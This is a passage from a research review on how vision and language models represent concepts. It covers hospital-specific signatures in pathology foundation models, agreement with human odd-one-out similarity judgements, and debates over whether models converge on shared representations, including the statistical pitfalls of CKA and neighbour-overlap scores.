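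The evidence suggests that the augmentations explain much of DINOv2's resistance to processing and camera traces. Ramos and colleagues trained an image-text model with and without DINOv2's colour augmentations. The augmentations greatly weakened the processing traces but affected the camera traces less consistently. The same augmentations reduced sensitivity in Stojnić's networks, which learned from labels. However, neither group trained DINOv2 without its augmentations. SigLIP, an image-text model, is also an exception because it encodes compression less than CLIP does, even though SigLIP doesn't use strong augmentations. If the augmentations are the main cause, DINOv2's resistance to camera traces results from its designers' choices.

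### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Those choices may not suit other kinds of image. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that laboratories stain and scan. Several groups have trained large self-supervised models on these scans. The models are called pathology foundation models because developers can adapt them to many diagnostic tasks. Each hospital's stains and scanners leave distinctive traces in its images, and both views of a patch of tissue share them. Augmentations can alter some of these traces, such as colour, but probably leave enough to help the model match the two views.

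de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches from five medical centres and five types of cancer. They had earlier seen tissue images cluster by hospital in networks trained with DINO. To measure this, they compared how often a patch's 50 nearest neighbours shared its cancer type and how often they shared its hospital:

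$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same hospital}}$$

with both counts added up over all the patches. If an average of 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, $R$ is 0.75, and the hospital is the more prominent feature. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, less than the 0.84 of its predecessor Phikon. Linear probes identified the hospital with 93–99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69–83%.

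The prominence of hospital information also affected the errors. De Jong and colleagues looked at patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type. If the hospital made no difference, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for an error would come from the patch's own hospital. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. A linear classifier can give less weight to the hospital, but it tended to make mistakes on the same patches.

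The models that identified cancer types best also tended to identify hospitals best. De Jong and colleagues ask whether the hospital signature contributes to their high cancer scores. It may, but a model that simply records more detail would also do better at both tasks.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended the tests to 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, reports that their benchmark contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, and that they could identify the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier associated with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877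 on a later version of the robustness index, and that those trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692).

Models that combined images with text reports were among the most robust, whereas Ramos and colleagues found the opposite for cameras. A likely reason is that pathology reports describe the tissue and contain little information about the scanner, while the subjects in web captions correlate with the camera. Text can therefore strengthen or weaken a shortcut, depending on what the text correlates with.

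The differences between hospitals do not always cause serious errors. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that several foundation models performed well on soft-tissue tumours despite changes in stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve foundation models with older convolutional networks under eleven realistic changes to the images. The foundation models were consistently more robust, although the largest were no better than mid-sized ones. Pretraining therefore seems to have reduced the errors caused by such changes, but not eliminated them.

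Developers can weaken the hospital signature after training by standardising the stain colours or by correcting the representations for differences between hospitals. Kömen and colleagues found that these methods reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small addition to a model with strong augmentations and found fewer traces of the source dataset. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the signature completely and without bias after training. Hospitals treat different groups of patients, so the signature is correlated with medically relevant properties such as cancer risk, and removing it may also remove some information about those properties.

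## Comparisons of model representations with human judgements

Besides auditing models for particular shortcuts, researchers can test whether a model groups things as people do. If people consider a lizard more like a dog than a lettuce, a representation built on human concepts should place the lizard closer to the dog than to the lettuce.

### The odd-one-out task

Psychologists have long measured such groupings by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Whoever picks one picture has in effect judged the other two to be the most similar pair. An image network can take the same test without any instructions. The researcher computes its representation $x$ of each picture and measures the similarity of each pair, usually with the cosine:

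$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i^{\top}x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

In the odd-one-out task, the network's choice is the picture left out of the most similar pair. Suppose the similarity is 0.6 for a lizard and a lettuce, 0.5 for the lizard and a dog, and 0.2 for the dog and the lettuce. The network then picks the dog, perhaps because the other two are green, while most people would pick the lettuce. A linear probe might still identify all three pictures correctly, so the task measures which features are prominent more than which ones the network encodes.

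Most of the studies here use THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 objects, with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people who were asked to pick the odd one out of three pictures. People often disagree because some triplets have no obvious answer. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that the choice is obvious for "cat, dog, candelabra" but not for "knife, table, candelabra". In an earlier release of the data, 25 people answered each of 1,000 triplets, and they disagreed so often that even an ideal predictor would match only about 67% of individual answers. Guessing would match 33%, so the useful range for a model's score is from 33% to about 67%.

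### What mattered in earlier models

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested models available in 2022 and found almost no correlation (0.099) between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy, which measures how often a model picks the same odd one out as people do. Agreement with people varied a lot with the training objective, even among networks of the same design, but differed little between designs trained with the same objective. The number of parameters made no difference.

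Among self-supervised methods, the contrastive ones (SimCLR and MoCo v2) matched human judgements better than three joint-embedding methods that don't use negatives, although those three scored higher on ImageNet. Two older methods did much worse than all five. One trains the network to solve a jigsaw puzzle made from pieces of a picture, and the other trains it to predict how far a picture has been rotated. A network can probably solve much of either task from edges and typical layouts, without representing what the object is.

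The networks that agreed best with human judgements were trained on captioned images or on a collection of billions of labelled photographs. But the captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images and gave similar results, so the researchers doubted that more data alone would close the gap between networks and people.

### The missing broad categories

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) identified where much of the remaining gap between newer models and human judgements lies. They collected human judgements on three kinds of image triplet in a new dataset called Levels. Some triplets mix broadly different categories, some stay within one category, and some contain two pictures from one class and one from another. They tested a range of pretrained image models before and after fine-tuning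 on approximated human judgements. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models matched the majority human answer, and the last column shows how often one person matched the majority of the others.

| Triplets | Before | After | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Within one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Two of one class, one of another | 70–94 | 93–94 | 89 |

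Before fine-tuning, the weakest model scored close to chance on the broad triplets, and the best, the self-supervised DINOv2, reached 57%. The networks trained on labels did very well on the class triplets, so their representations captured which pictures showed the same kind of thing, but not how the kinds relate. In one of these networks, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background, but after fine-tuning they lay closer to other animals. The models could beat an individual person's score because the majority answer averages out individual quirks.

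Common objectives do little to make a network learn these broad relations. The penalty for labeling a lizard "dog" is no smaller than for labeling it "lettuce". Distant pairs also have little effect in contrastive learning at a low temperature.

The fine-tuning had three steps. The researchers first fitted a correction to one model's representations so that its choices matched the answers in THINGS:

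$$x'=Wx+b$$

A penalty kept $W$ close to a plain rescaling, to preserve the fine distinctions the model already made. The corrected model, called the teacher, matched 61.7% of the human answers. It then sorted ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and judged ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The researchers fine-tuned other models to reproduce the teacher's judgements, including how uncertain it was.

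According to the 2024 preprint of the same study, accuracy on THINGS rose from 35–51% to 60–63%. That was to be expected because the teacher had learned from THINGS, but agreement with human judgements also rose on collections the teacher had not seen. Fine-tuning also improved classification from a single labelled picture per class in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On photographs selected because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

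### Getting closer to people without their similarity judgements

This repair may not require human answers. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into a few very broad classes. To make the classes, they found the direction along which a pretrained network's representations of the ImageNet photographs varied most, then split the photographs at the median to get two classes. Splitting them again along the next two directions gave four and then eight. Each label carried at most three bits, compared with about ten for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

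A small network trained on just eight classes derived from CLIP agreed with the human judgements in THINGS better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including versions of CLIP and DINO. Training with coarse classes on only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training set, still gave better agreement than training with 1,000 classes on all the photographs. The eight-class network was closer to the human judgements than the 1,000-class network on 82% of the objects.

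The classes did have to be meaningful. When Mehta and Bonner split the photographs by raw pixel values, the resulting networks resembled activity in the brain's higher visual areas less than an untrained network did. Networks trained on eight handmade classes (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) resembled this activity more than those trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but slightly less than those trained on classes from CLIP.

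Part of this success comes from the way similarity was measured. Mehta and Bonner compared the full pattern of similarities between objects, and Lampinen and colleagues showed that such comparisons give most weight to whatever dominates a representation. People's answers to random triplets depend heavily on broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles. A network with the same few clusters will therefore score well even if it is poor at telling a wolf from a dog. The researchers accept that fine-grained recognition needs further learning.

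In *Generative Uncertainty as a Self-Supervised Signal for Semantic Similarity Learning*, a study of video models, Pallotta, Raoufi and colleagues (2026) improved agreement with human judgements by removing parts of a representation. They used a video generator to make three clips from each of 200 descriptions. Half described everyday scenes, for which the clips came out much alike. The rest covered specialised subjects such as surgery and microscopy, for which the clips varied more. They then learned a mask that keeps or drops each entry of a representation, training it to give clips of the same everyday scene similar representations and clips of the same specialised subject different ones.

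For V-JEPA 2.1, which predicts representations, the mask kept 32.2% of the entries and raised the average correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.311 to 0.354. For VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs hidden parts of a video, it kept 42.0% and raised the correlation from 0.449 to 0.461. These gains are modest, but standard ways of selecting features without labels generally did not match them, so dropping entries is not enough to produce them. The discarded entries may still matter for other tasks.

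### Were the concepts there all along?

If a simple correction makes a model group objects as people do, the correction may have only uncovered human concepts the model already had, or it may have added them from millions of people's answers.

The mathematics of the correction partly supports the first reading, because multiplying a representation by a matrix can stretch or shrink its directions but can't add information about a picture that the network failed to encode. In the 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted such a matrix on some objects and tested it on others. Agreement with human judgements rose on the new objects, and also on two collections for which people had arranged pictures on a screen instead of choosing an odd one out. The matrix had therefore captured general distinctions, such as animal versus tool, rather than just the answers it was fitted to.

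But the correction is larger than it looks. For a representation of 1,000 numbers, the matrix has a million entries, which were fitted to human answers. The same network would allow many other reweightings, including one that sorts everything by colour, and the human data determined which one was used.

The coarse-class and video results weaken that objection, because neither method used human similarity judgements. Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends when they took their classes from DINOv3, which was trained without labels or captions. The broad distinctions that people care about must therefore be among the largest sources of variation in its representation. The studies still involved other human choices, though, because people selected the photographs in ImageNet and the two kinds of description in the video study.

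Mehta and Bonner also found that the coarse classes overlapped in the network they came from, which encoded the classes but was not organised by them. An existing network reduced to its leading directions did not match brain activity as well as a network trained on the coarse classes. Coarse training had therefore reorganised the representation rather than only removing detail.

Some of the information people use to judge similarity was hard to recover from the models' representations. After the linear correction, the best models of 2022 reached 60–61.5% on THINGS, while a model fitted directly to the human answers reached about 64%. The corrected networks did well on food and animals and worse on objects related to sport or royalty. Grouping objects by sport or royalty presumably depends on knowing what they are for, which a photograph may not show.

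A learning experiment helps to separate the two readings. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had 91 people learn by trial and error which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like the object in each picture, based on a hidden rule such as whether the object was metallic. Another 82 people learned which of two pictures would earn more points. Simple linear models learned the same tasks from the representations of 86 networks. Versions of CLIP predicted people's choices best. Three kinds of representation that other researchers had adjusted to be more human-like did not consistently improve the predictions. This would be expected if the adjustments mostly change how prominent features are, because a learner that gets feedback on every trial can find a faint feature and reweight it.

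The evidence suggests that pretrained networks encode the distinctions between broad categories of everyday objects but do not make them prominent. Human judgements or a coarser objective can make them more so. This partly supports Wentworth's claim that later training will find human concepts ready for use. However, encoding the distinctions may not be enough, since reorganising the representation usually helped when a classifier learned from only one example of each class.

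### The same answer for different reasons

A model can also agree with people without using the same concepts. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for the properties behind human and model choices of the odd one out. They applied the same statistical method to the human answers in THINGS and to 20 million choices by VGG-16, an older network trained on ImageNet labels. The method gives each object a short list of non-negative scores, chosen to best predict the odd one out. It found 68 properties for people and 70 for the network.

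Raters who did not know whether a property came from people or the network judged that most of the human properties concerned meaning, such as being food. More of the network's properties were visual, such as being round or green, or mixed the two. The overall patterns of similarity had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of properties reached 0.80. But the network's "animal" property, despite closely matching the human one, was also high for cages and mesh and low for some pictures of animals. Cages often appear in photographs with animals, so the network seems to be using context, as in the example of the cow and the green field. In a sizeable share of the choices on which people and the network agreed, they relied on different properties.

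VGG-16 learned from labels, so this is indirect evidence about self-supervised training. The researchers also found a visual bias in four other networks. It was smaller in CLIP, which suggests that training with captions reduces the bias but does not remove it.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested directly whether people can understand the features of six image models. They used sparse autoencoders to split each model's activity into thousands of features. For each one they tested, participants saw pictures that strongly activated it, with the relevant regions marked. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture. Others described it in words. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the scores were:

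| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 |

Participants' descriptions also agreed with each other most for ViT-B and least for DINOv2, although people felt most confident about DINOv2's features. Features were easier to understand if they responded to a small part of the picture and if the model's representation matched people's broad categories. Neither a match with people's finer perceptual judgements nor the model's performance on other tasks predicted how understandable its features were.

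These correlations are fragile because they come from only six models. The researchers also chose features by their importance for recognising ImageNet classes, which may have favoured the networks trained on labels. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that stronger pretraining automatically produces features people recognise.

### Language models

Language models agree surprisingly well with people about everyday objects, given that the people saw pictures and the models read text. In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description and supplies the word. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should produce "moon". They gave Meta's LLaMA3-70B some solved examples and a new description, then recorded its representation just before it named the object.

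Similarities between these representations matched 63.2% of the human answers in THINGS, where the ceiling was about 68%. Word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed representation based on the words near it, matched 48.1%. The language model's representations also placed objects in the right broad category, such as animal or food, 92% of the time, compared with 78% for word embeddings. LLaMA3-70B did about as well as image models fine-tuned on similarity judgements, without any such fine-tuning itself. However, it needed examples in the prompt, and its accuracy levelled off only after 48.

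This is good evidence that predicting text is enough to produce human-like groupings of objects, though the text already uses human categories.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 openly available language models to see which features of their design and training are associated with agreement with human judgements. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects from THINGS, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. The researchers used each model's answers to build a map of the objects and measured how much of the human map this explained.

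Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable answers, was the strongest predictor of agreement. Wider internal layers and the ability to read longer texts also predicted better agreement. Larger models did better on average (a correlation of 0.45), but size did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Training on images as well as text did not help. With the other factors held constant, it was associated with lower agreement, though few of the models had such training.

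Instruction tuning brought objects of the same category closer together and moved different categories apart, much as fine-tuning did in the image models. But these maps came from answers to questions, and a model with only pretraining may answer badly because it has not been trained to follow instructions. Agreement with people did correlate with scores on a test of instruction-following (0.68). Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from better use of the same concepts rather than from changes in the concepts. Xu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reading the representations directly.

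### More abstract tasks

Pretrained networks agree with people less about abstract relations than about objects. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 pretrained networks with macaques, American adults and children, and the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. All chose which picture matched a sample. The match depended on what the pictures showed in one task, on how regular a shape was in another, and on a relation between items in the most abstract task. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices moved further from those of human adults, and so did the monkeys'. Yet the networks' internal patterns of similarity still shared structure with those of every human group. According to another summary of the work, larger models sometimes did better on shapes and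 relations, but size could reduce agreement with people about meaning.

Regular shapes are a good test because people seem unusually sensitive to them. *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people and monkeys looked for the odd shape among six. People did best when the shapes were regular, such as squares, but regularity made no difference to the monkeys. A model built on symbols fitted the human results better than a standard image network did. The 2023 paper reports that a network can show the human pattern if its design restricts it to using the similarities between shapes. A newer study, *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026), finds that networks of various designs can match people well on shapes if the right layer is chosen. The gap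 between networks and people may therefore depend on which layer researchers examine as well as on what networks learn.

Human similarity judgements also change with context, which a fixed set of distances cannot capture. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the dog seems the odd one out, because the others are vehicles. When a picture of a deer is shown alongside them, people choose the canoe, because the others contain animals. Reweighting a model's features based on the context picture improved its odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%, and also helped models already fine-tuned on human judgements.

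These comparisons leave out concepts like honesty, fairness and consent, the kind that matters most for alignment. THINGS covers only concrete nouns that a photograph can show. Xu and colleagues found that language models can name abstract concepts from their definitions, but a model that can name fairness may still disagree with people about which decisions are fair. A moral version of the odd-one-out task would also need a human standard for comparison. People match each other's choices only about two thirds of the time on household objects, and on moral questions the answer may depend much more on whom the researchers ask.

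## Comparisons of models with one another

Researchers can also compare models with each other. This requires no human answers and works for any input. If networks with different designs, data and objectives learn similar representations, the similarity may come from the world their data describe. This would support the claim that capable learners converge on natural abstractions.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

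In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. They compare photographs and sentences to these shadows, and hypothesize that networks trained on either kind of data come to represent the real things it depicts.

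To compare two models, Huh and colleagues gave both the same inputs and found each input's ten nearest neighbours in each model's representation. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $k$ is the number of neighbours, and $N_A(i)$ is the set of neighbours of input $i$ in model A. If two models share three of the ten neighbours of a lighthouse picture, that picture scores 0.3. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers gave images to one and the matching captions to the other.

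Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 standard visual tasks were more alike when tested on 1,000 photographs of places. But 60 of the 78 were contrastive networks trained on many different image datasets, some of them artificial, so the weaker models probably also differed more in their training data.

On 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, language models that predicted text better were more similar to vision models, including DINOv2, which was trained without captions. Similarity also rose when the captions were more detailed. The highest overlap was 0.16, meaning that two models shared an average of 1.6 of ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences.

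"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence between models. The first is the number of tasks, since each additional task leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. The second is capacity, because a larger network is more likely to be able to learn the best representation, if one exists. The third is simplicity bias, a tendency toward simple solutions that narrows the many ways a large network could fit the same data. The paper suggests that this bias grows with network size.

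Simplicity bias can thus make models converge and rely on shortcuts at the same time. Shah and colleagues' networks agreed because they all relied on the digit, and comparing their answers on ordinary test pictures would not have revealed that they ignored the vehicle. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one purpose may rely on shortcuts, and limit their argument to systems that do well on many tasks.

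They also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world, in which every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and either is enough to identify the event. A contrastive learner that treats observations close together in time as positive pairs then reaches its lowest loss when the similarity of two observations $a$ and $b$ is

$$f(a)^{\top}f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

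where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur close together and $c$ is a constant. A learner that sees only images and one that sees only text end up with the same similarities, because they observe the same events. Real images and sentences match less neatly, since no photograph can show a belief in free speech. But colours provide some support. Huh and colleagues made one map of colours from how often they occur together in images and others from language models, and all of them roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

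The formula also shows why convergence on reality would not remove shortcuts. Suppose that cows appear in 1% of scenes, grass in 20%, and both in 0.8%. They appear together four times as often as chance predicts, which adds 2 bits to their similarity. If cows appear on beaches a tenth as often as chance predicts, their similarity to beaches falls by 3.3 bits. Two models that learned these statistics perfectly would both represent cows as similar to grass, and a classifier built on either representation could still confuse the two. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes a related philosophical objection, that apparent agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations and that convergence alone doesn't settle what a representation is about.

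### Scores that rise by chance

Another common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, the researcher makes a table of how similar every input is to every other, then subtracts the averages. CKA measures how closely the resulting tables, $\bar K$ and $\bar L$, match:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

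CKA equals 1 when two models' tables of similarities between inputs match up to a change of scale. It counts every pair of inputs, however unrelated, while neighbour overlap considers only the closest ones. Huh and colleagues preferred neighbour overlap partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend of alignment between models, and they doubted that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates matters.

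Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on such measures by chance, for two reasons. One is width, the number $d$ of values in a representation. Suppose two models represent $n$ inputs with independent random numbers. Each input still resembles itself more than any other, so both similarity tables have high values on the diagonal, and these values match. The diagonal stands out more as the representations get wider. The chance level of CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, which grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$ while that ratio is small. With 1,024 inputs, it is 0.2 for representations of 256 numbers and 0.8 for representations of 4,096. Real representations vary along fewer independent directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width.

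Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem. If two models' neighbour lists are unrelated, each neighbour in one list has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of appearing in the other. With $k = 10$ neighbours and $n = 1{,}024$ inputs, the expected overlap is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, however wide the models are. The 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found is well above this.

The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs, and two with 24 and 60 have 1,440. Even if all the scores are due to chance, the highest of 1,440 will usually exceed the highest of 288. Reporting the highest score therefore inflates neighbour overlap as well as CKA.

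Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep the images in order, pair them with captions at random, and calculate the score again. After many shuffles, they take the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the results exceed and treat it as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5, but 0.56 if $\tau$ is 0.1. The correction for depth applies each shuffle to all the layers and again takes the highest score, so $\tau$ includes the advantage of having more pairs to choose from.

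They then repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability (correlation 0.86). After the correction, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A measure sensitive to the distances between close neighbours showed no agreement after the correction. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them.

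### How much do the models share?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may remove real agreement. After shuffling, the highest CKA usually comes from the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers that agree most on the true pairs. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the real score, the correction can reverse a rising trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the real score grew faster, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When the researchers chose the layers in advance, corrected CKA still rose with size in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

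Their evidence for convergence is also fragile. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1, and even the trend that remained after the shuffling correction can depend on a minor choice in how researchers prepare the representations. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the correlation with model size went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

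In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the distinction between relations and distances matters more than the one between near and far. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After the shuffling correction, better models agreed more on which links belong to the tree, just as they agreed more on neighbours. Both the agreement and the trend weakened when the lengths of the shared links also had to match. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that models shared, so the tree mostly repeats the evidence from neighbours.

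Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They treat a representation as a sum of a few attributes plus noise. A lemon, for example, might be "yellow", "fruit" and "sour". If models agree on which attributes an object has but weight them differently, they will mostly agree on its neighbours but not on distances. If scarce data leaves more noise, models should also agree less on rare words than on common ones, and this is what they found among language models and text-embedding models. They also argue that wider models can keep attributes further apart, which reduces interference between the attributes. On this account, some of the rise in CKA with width could be real agreement.

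Neighbour overlap also depends on how many inputs are searched. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. A small collection may contain only a few cars, so a car's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. In a large collection, its nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose for the vision model and captions about the same make for the language model. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement.

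Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024, which explains at least part of the fall in overlap. Overlap stays stable when the number of neighbours is kept at 1% of the collection. The two papers therefore largely agree that vision and language models share coarse groupings, but disagree about how much the fall counts against convergence.

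To separate coarse from fine agreement, Koepke and colleagues gave the models ImageNet photographs and long captions, then measured how well the models' distances between inputs matched. The correlation was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three directions along which each model's representations varied most, and fell to 0.55 when they included all directions. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that convergence may mostly reflect the easiest features, though people also use broad categories such as animals and vehicles. The earlier trend of more agreement among more capable models may also have limits. It predicted that recent language models that do better on reasoning tests would agree more with DINOv2, but they did not.

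### Agreement on problems that models get wrong

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems and found that their representations were more similar on problems that few models solved than on problems that most solved. The reverse would be expected if models converged because they understood the world better. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. The gap was similar when they added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that few methods lead to the right answer in mathematics, so the models that succeed have to work alike.

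Untrained networks were even more similar to one another than trained ones. Across all the problems, their CKA was 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training, and their neighbour overlap was 0.592, compared with 0.435. These networks had learned nothing, so the similarity must come from their design and the inputs. An untrained network still preserves some information about which words a text contains, so problems with similar wording or layout probably become neighbours in every network.

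The CKA scores are raw, and the models' representations have many more dimensions than the roughly 200 problems in each difficulty group, so chance may account for part of the scores. Chance explains little of the neighbour overlap, because the overlap expected by chance here is at most about 0.025. The comparison with untrained networks is also compatible with models learning shared concepts, since training could replace similarity based on wording with a smaller amount of similarity based on meaning. But the comparison does show that a high score alone does not establish that models learned the same thing.

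The agreement was also concentrated in the earlier layers. Usama and Chang split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be right. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models that encode a question similarly may still process it differently.

### Telling the causes of agreement apart

Two models can agree because they learned the same real regularities in the world, trained on the same data, have the same design, or rely on the same shortcut. These causes overlap, since many shortcuts are themselves real regularities, such as cows standing on grass. None of them guarantees that the models will agree with people. For example, two networks that both sort pathology images by hospital would agree with each other but not with a pathologist.

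The best evidence that shared features tend to be human concepts comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They described each of 162 vision models by 50 properties, using 22,248 pictures of objects, and measured how often each property recurred in other models. For each of 1,059 properties, raters looked at the highest-scoring pictures. They found no recognisable pattern in 78% of the least shared properties, but in only 4% of the most shared ones. They judged that 80% of the most shared properties reflected a kind of object or concept, sometimes together with visual similarity. Models with more of the shared properties also predicted human similarity judgements better.

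This counts against the idea that vision models share only meaningless shortcuts. Design, objective and training data did not explain which properties recurred across models, and untrained networks scored near the bottom of the scale. But a property that reflects shared context could be mistaken for a concept. VGG-16's "animal" property was also high for cages, yet raters who see 64 pictures of animals would probably call it a concept. Unshared properties contributed as much as shared ones to each model's pattern of similarities, so much of what a model represents may be specific to that model.

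Controlled training can separate some of the causes. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied how much two networks' training data and tasks overlapped. In one test, both networks saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits but learned different labels. One might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn shape, digit and colour. Overlap in data and overlap in tasks each tended to raise similarity, and the two together raised it most. Much of the agreement between released models could come from this, since many of them train on the same web pages and towards similar goals. The experiment did not test for shortcuts, which call for a further change:

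| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared design | Compare networks before training, and networks of different designs | Agreement exists before training and is lower between designs |
| Shared data | Train the networks on separately collected data | Agreement falls |
| Shared shortcut | Test on inputs where the cue and the concept conflict | Networks agree with each other but not with people |
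| The world | Make all of these changes | Much of the agreement remains |

One study could combine these tests by planting a cue, as Stojnić and colleagues did when they matched compression settings to object classes. Researchers would put the cue in both, one or neither of two separately collected sets of photographs. They would train networks of several designs on each version, then test them on pictures whose compression setting matches the wrong class. People would judge the same pictures in an odd-one-out task. If the networks agreed only when both had learned from the cue, and people grouped the pictures differently, the cue would be responsible for the agreement. If networks trained without the cue agreed just as much, and people agreed with them, the objects themselves would be a better explanation.

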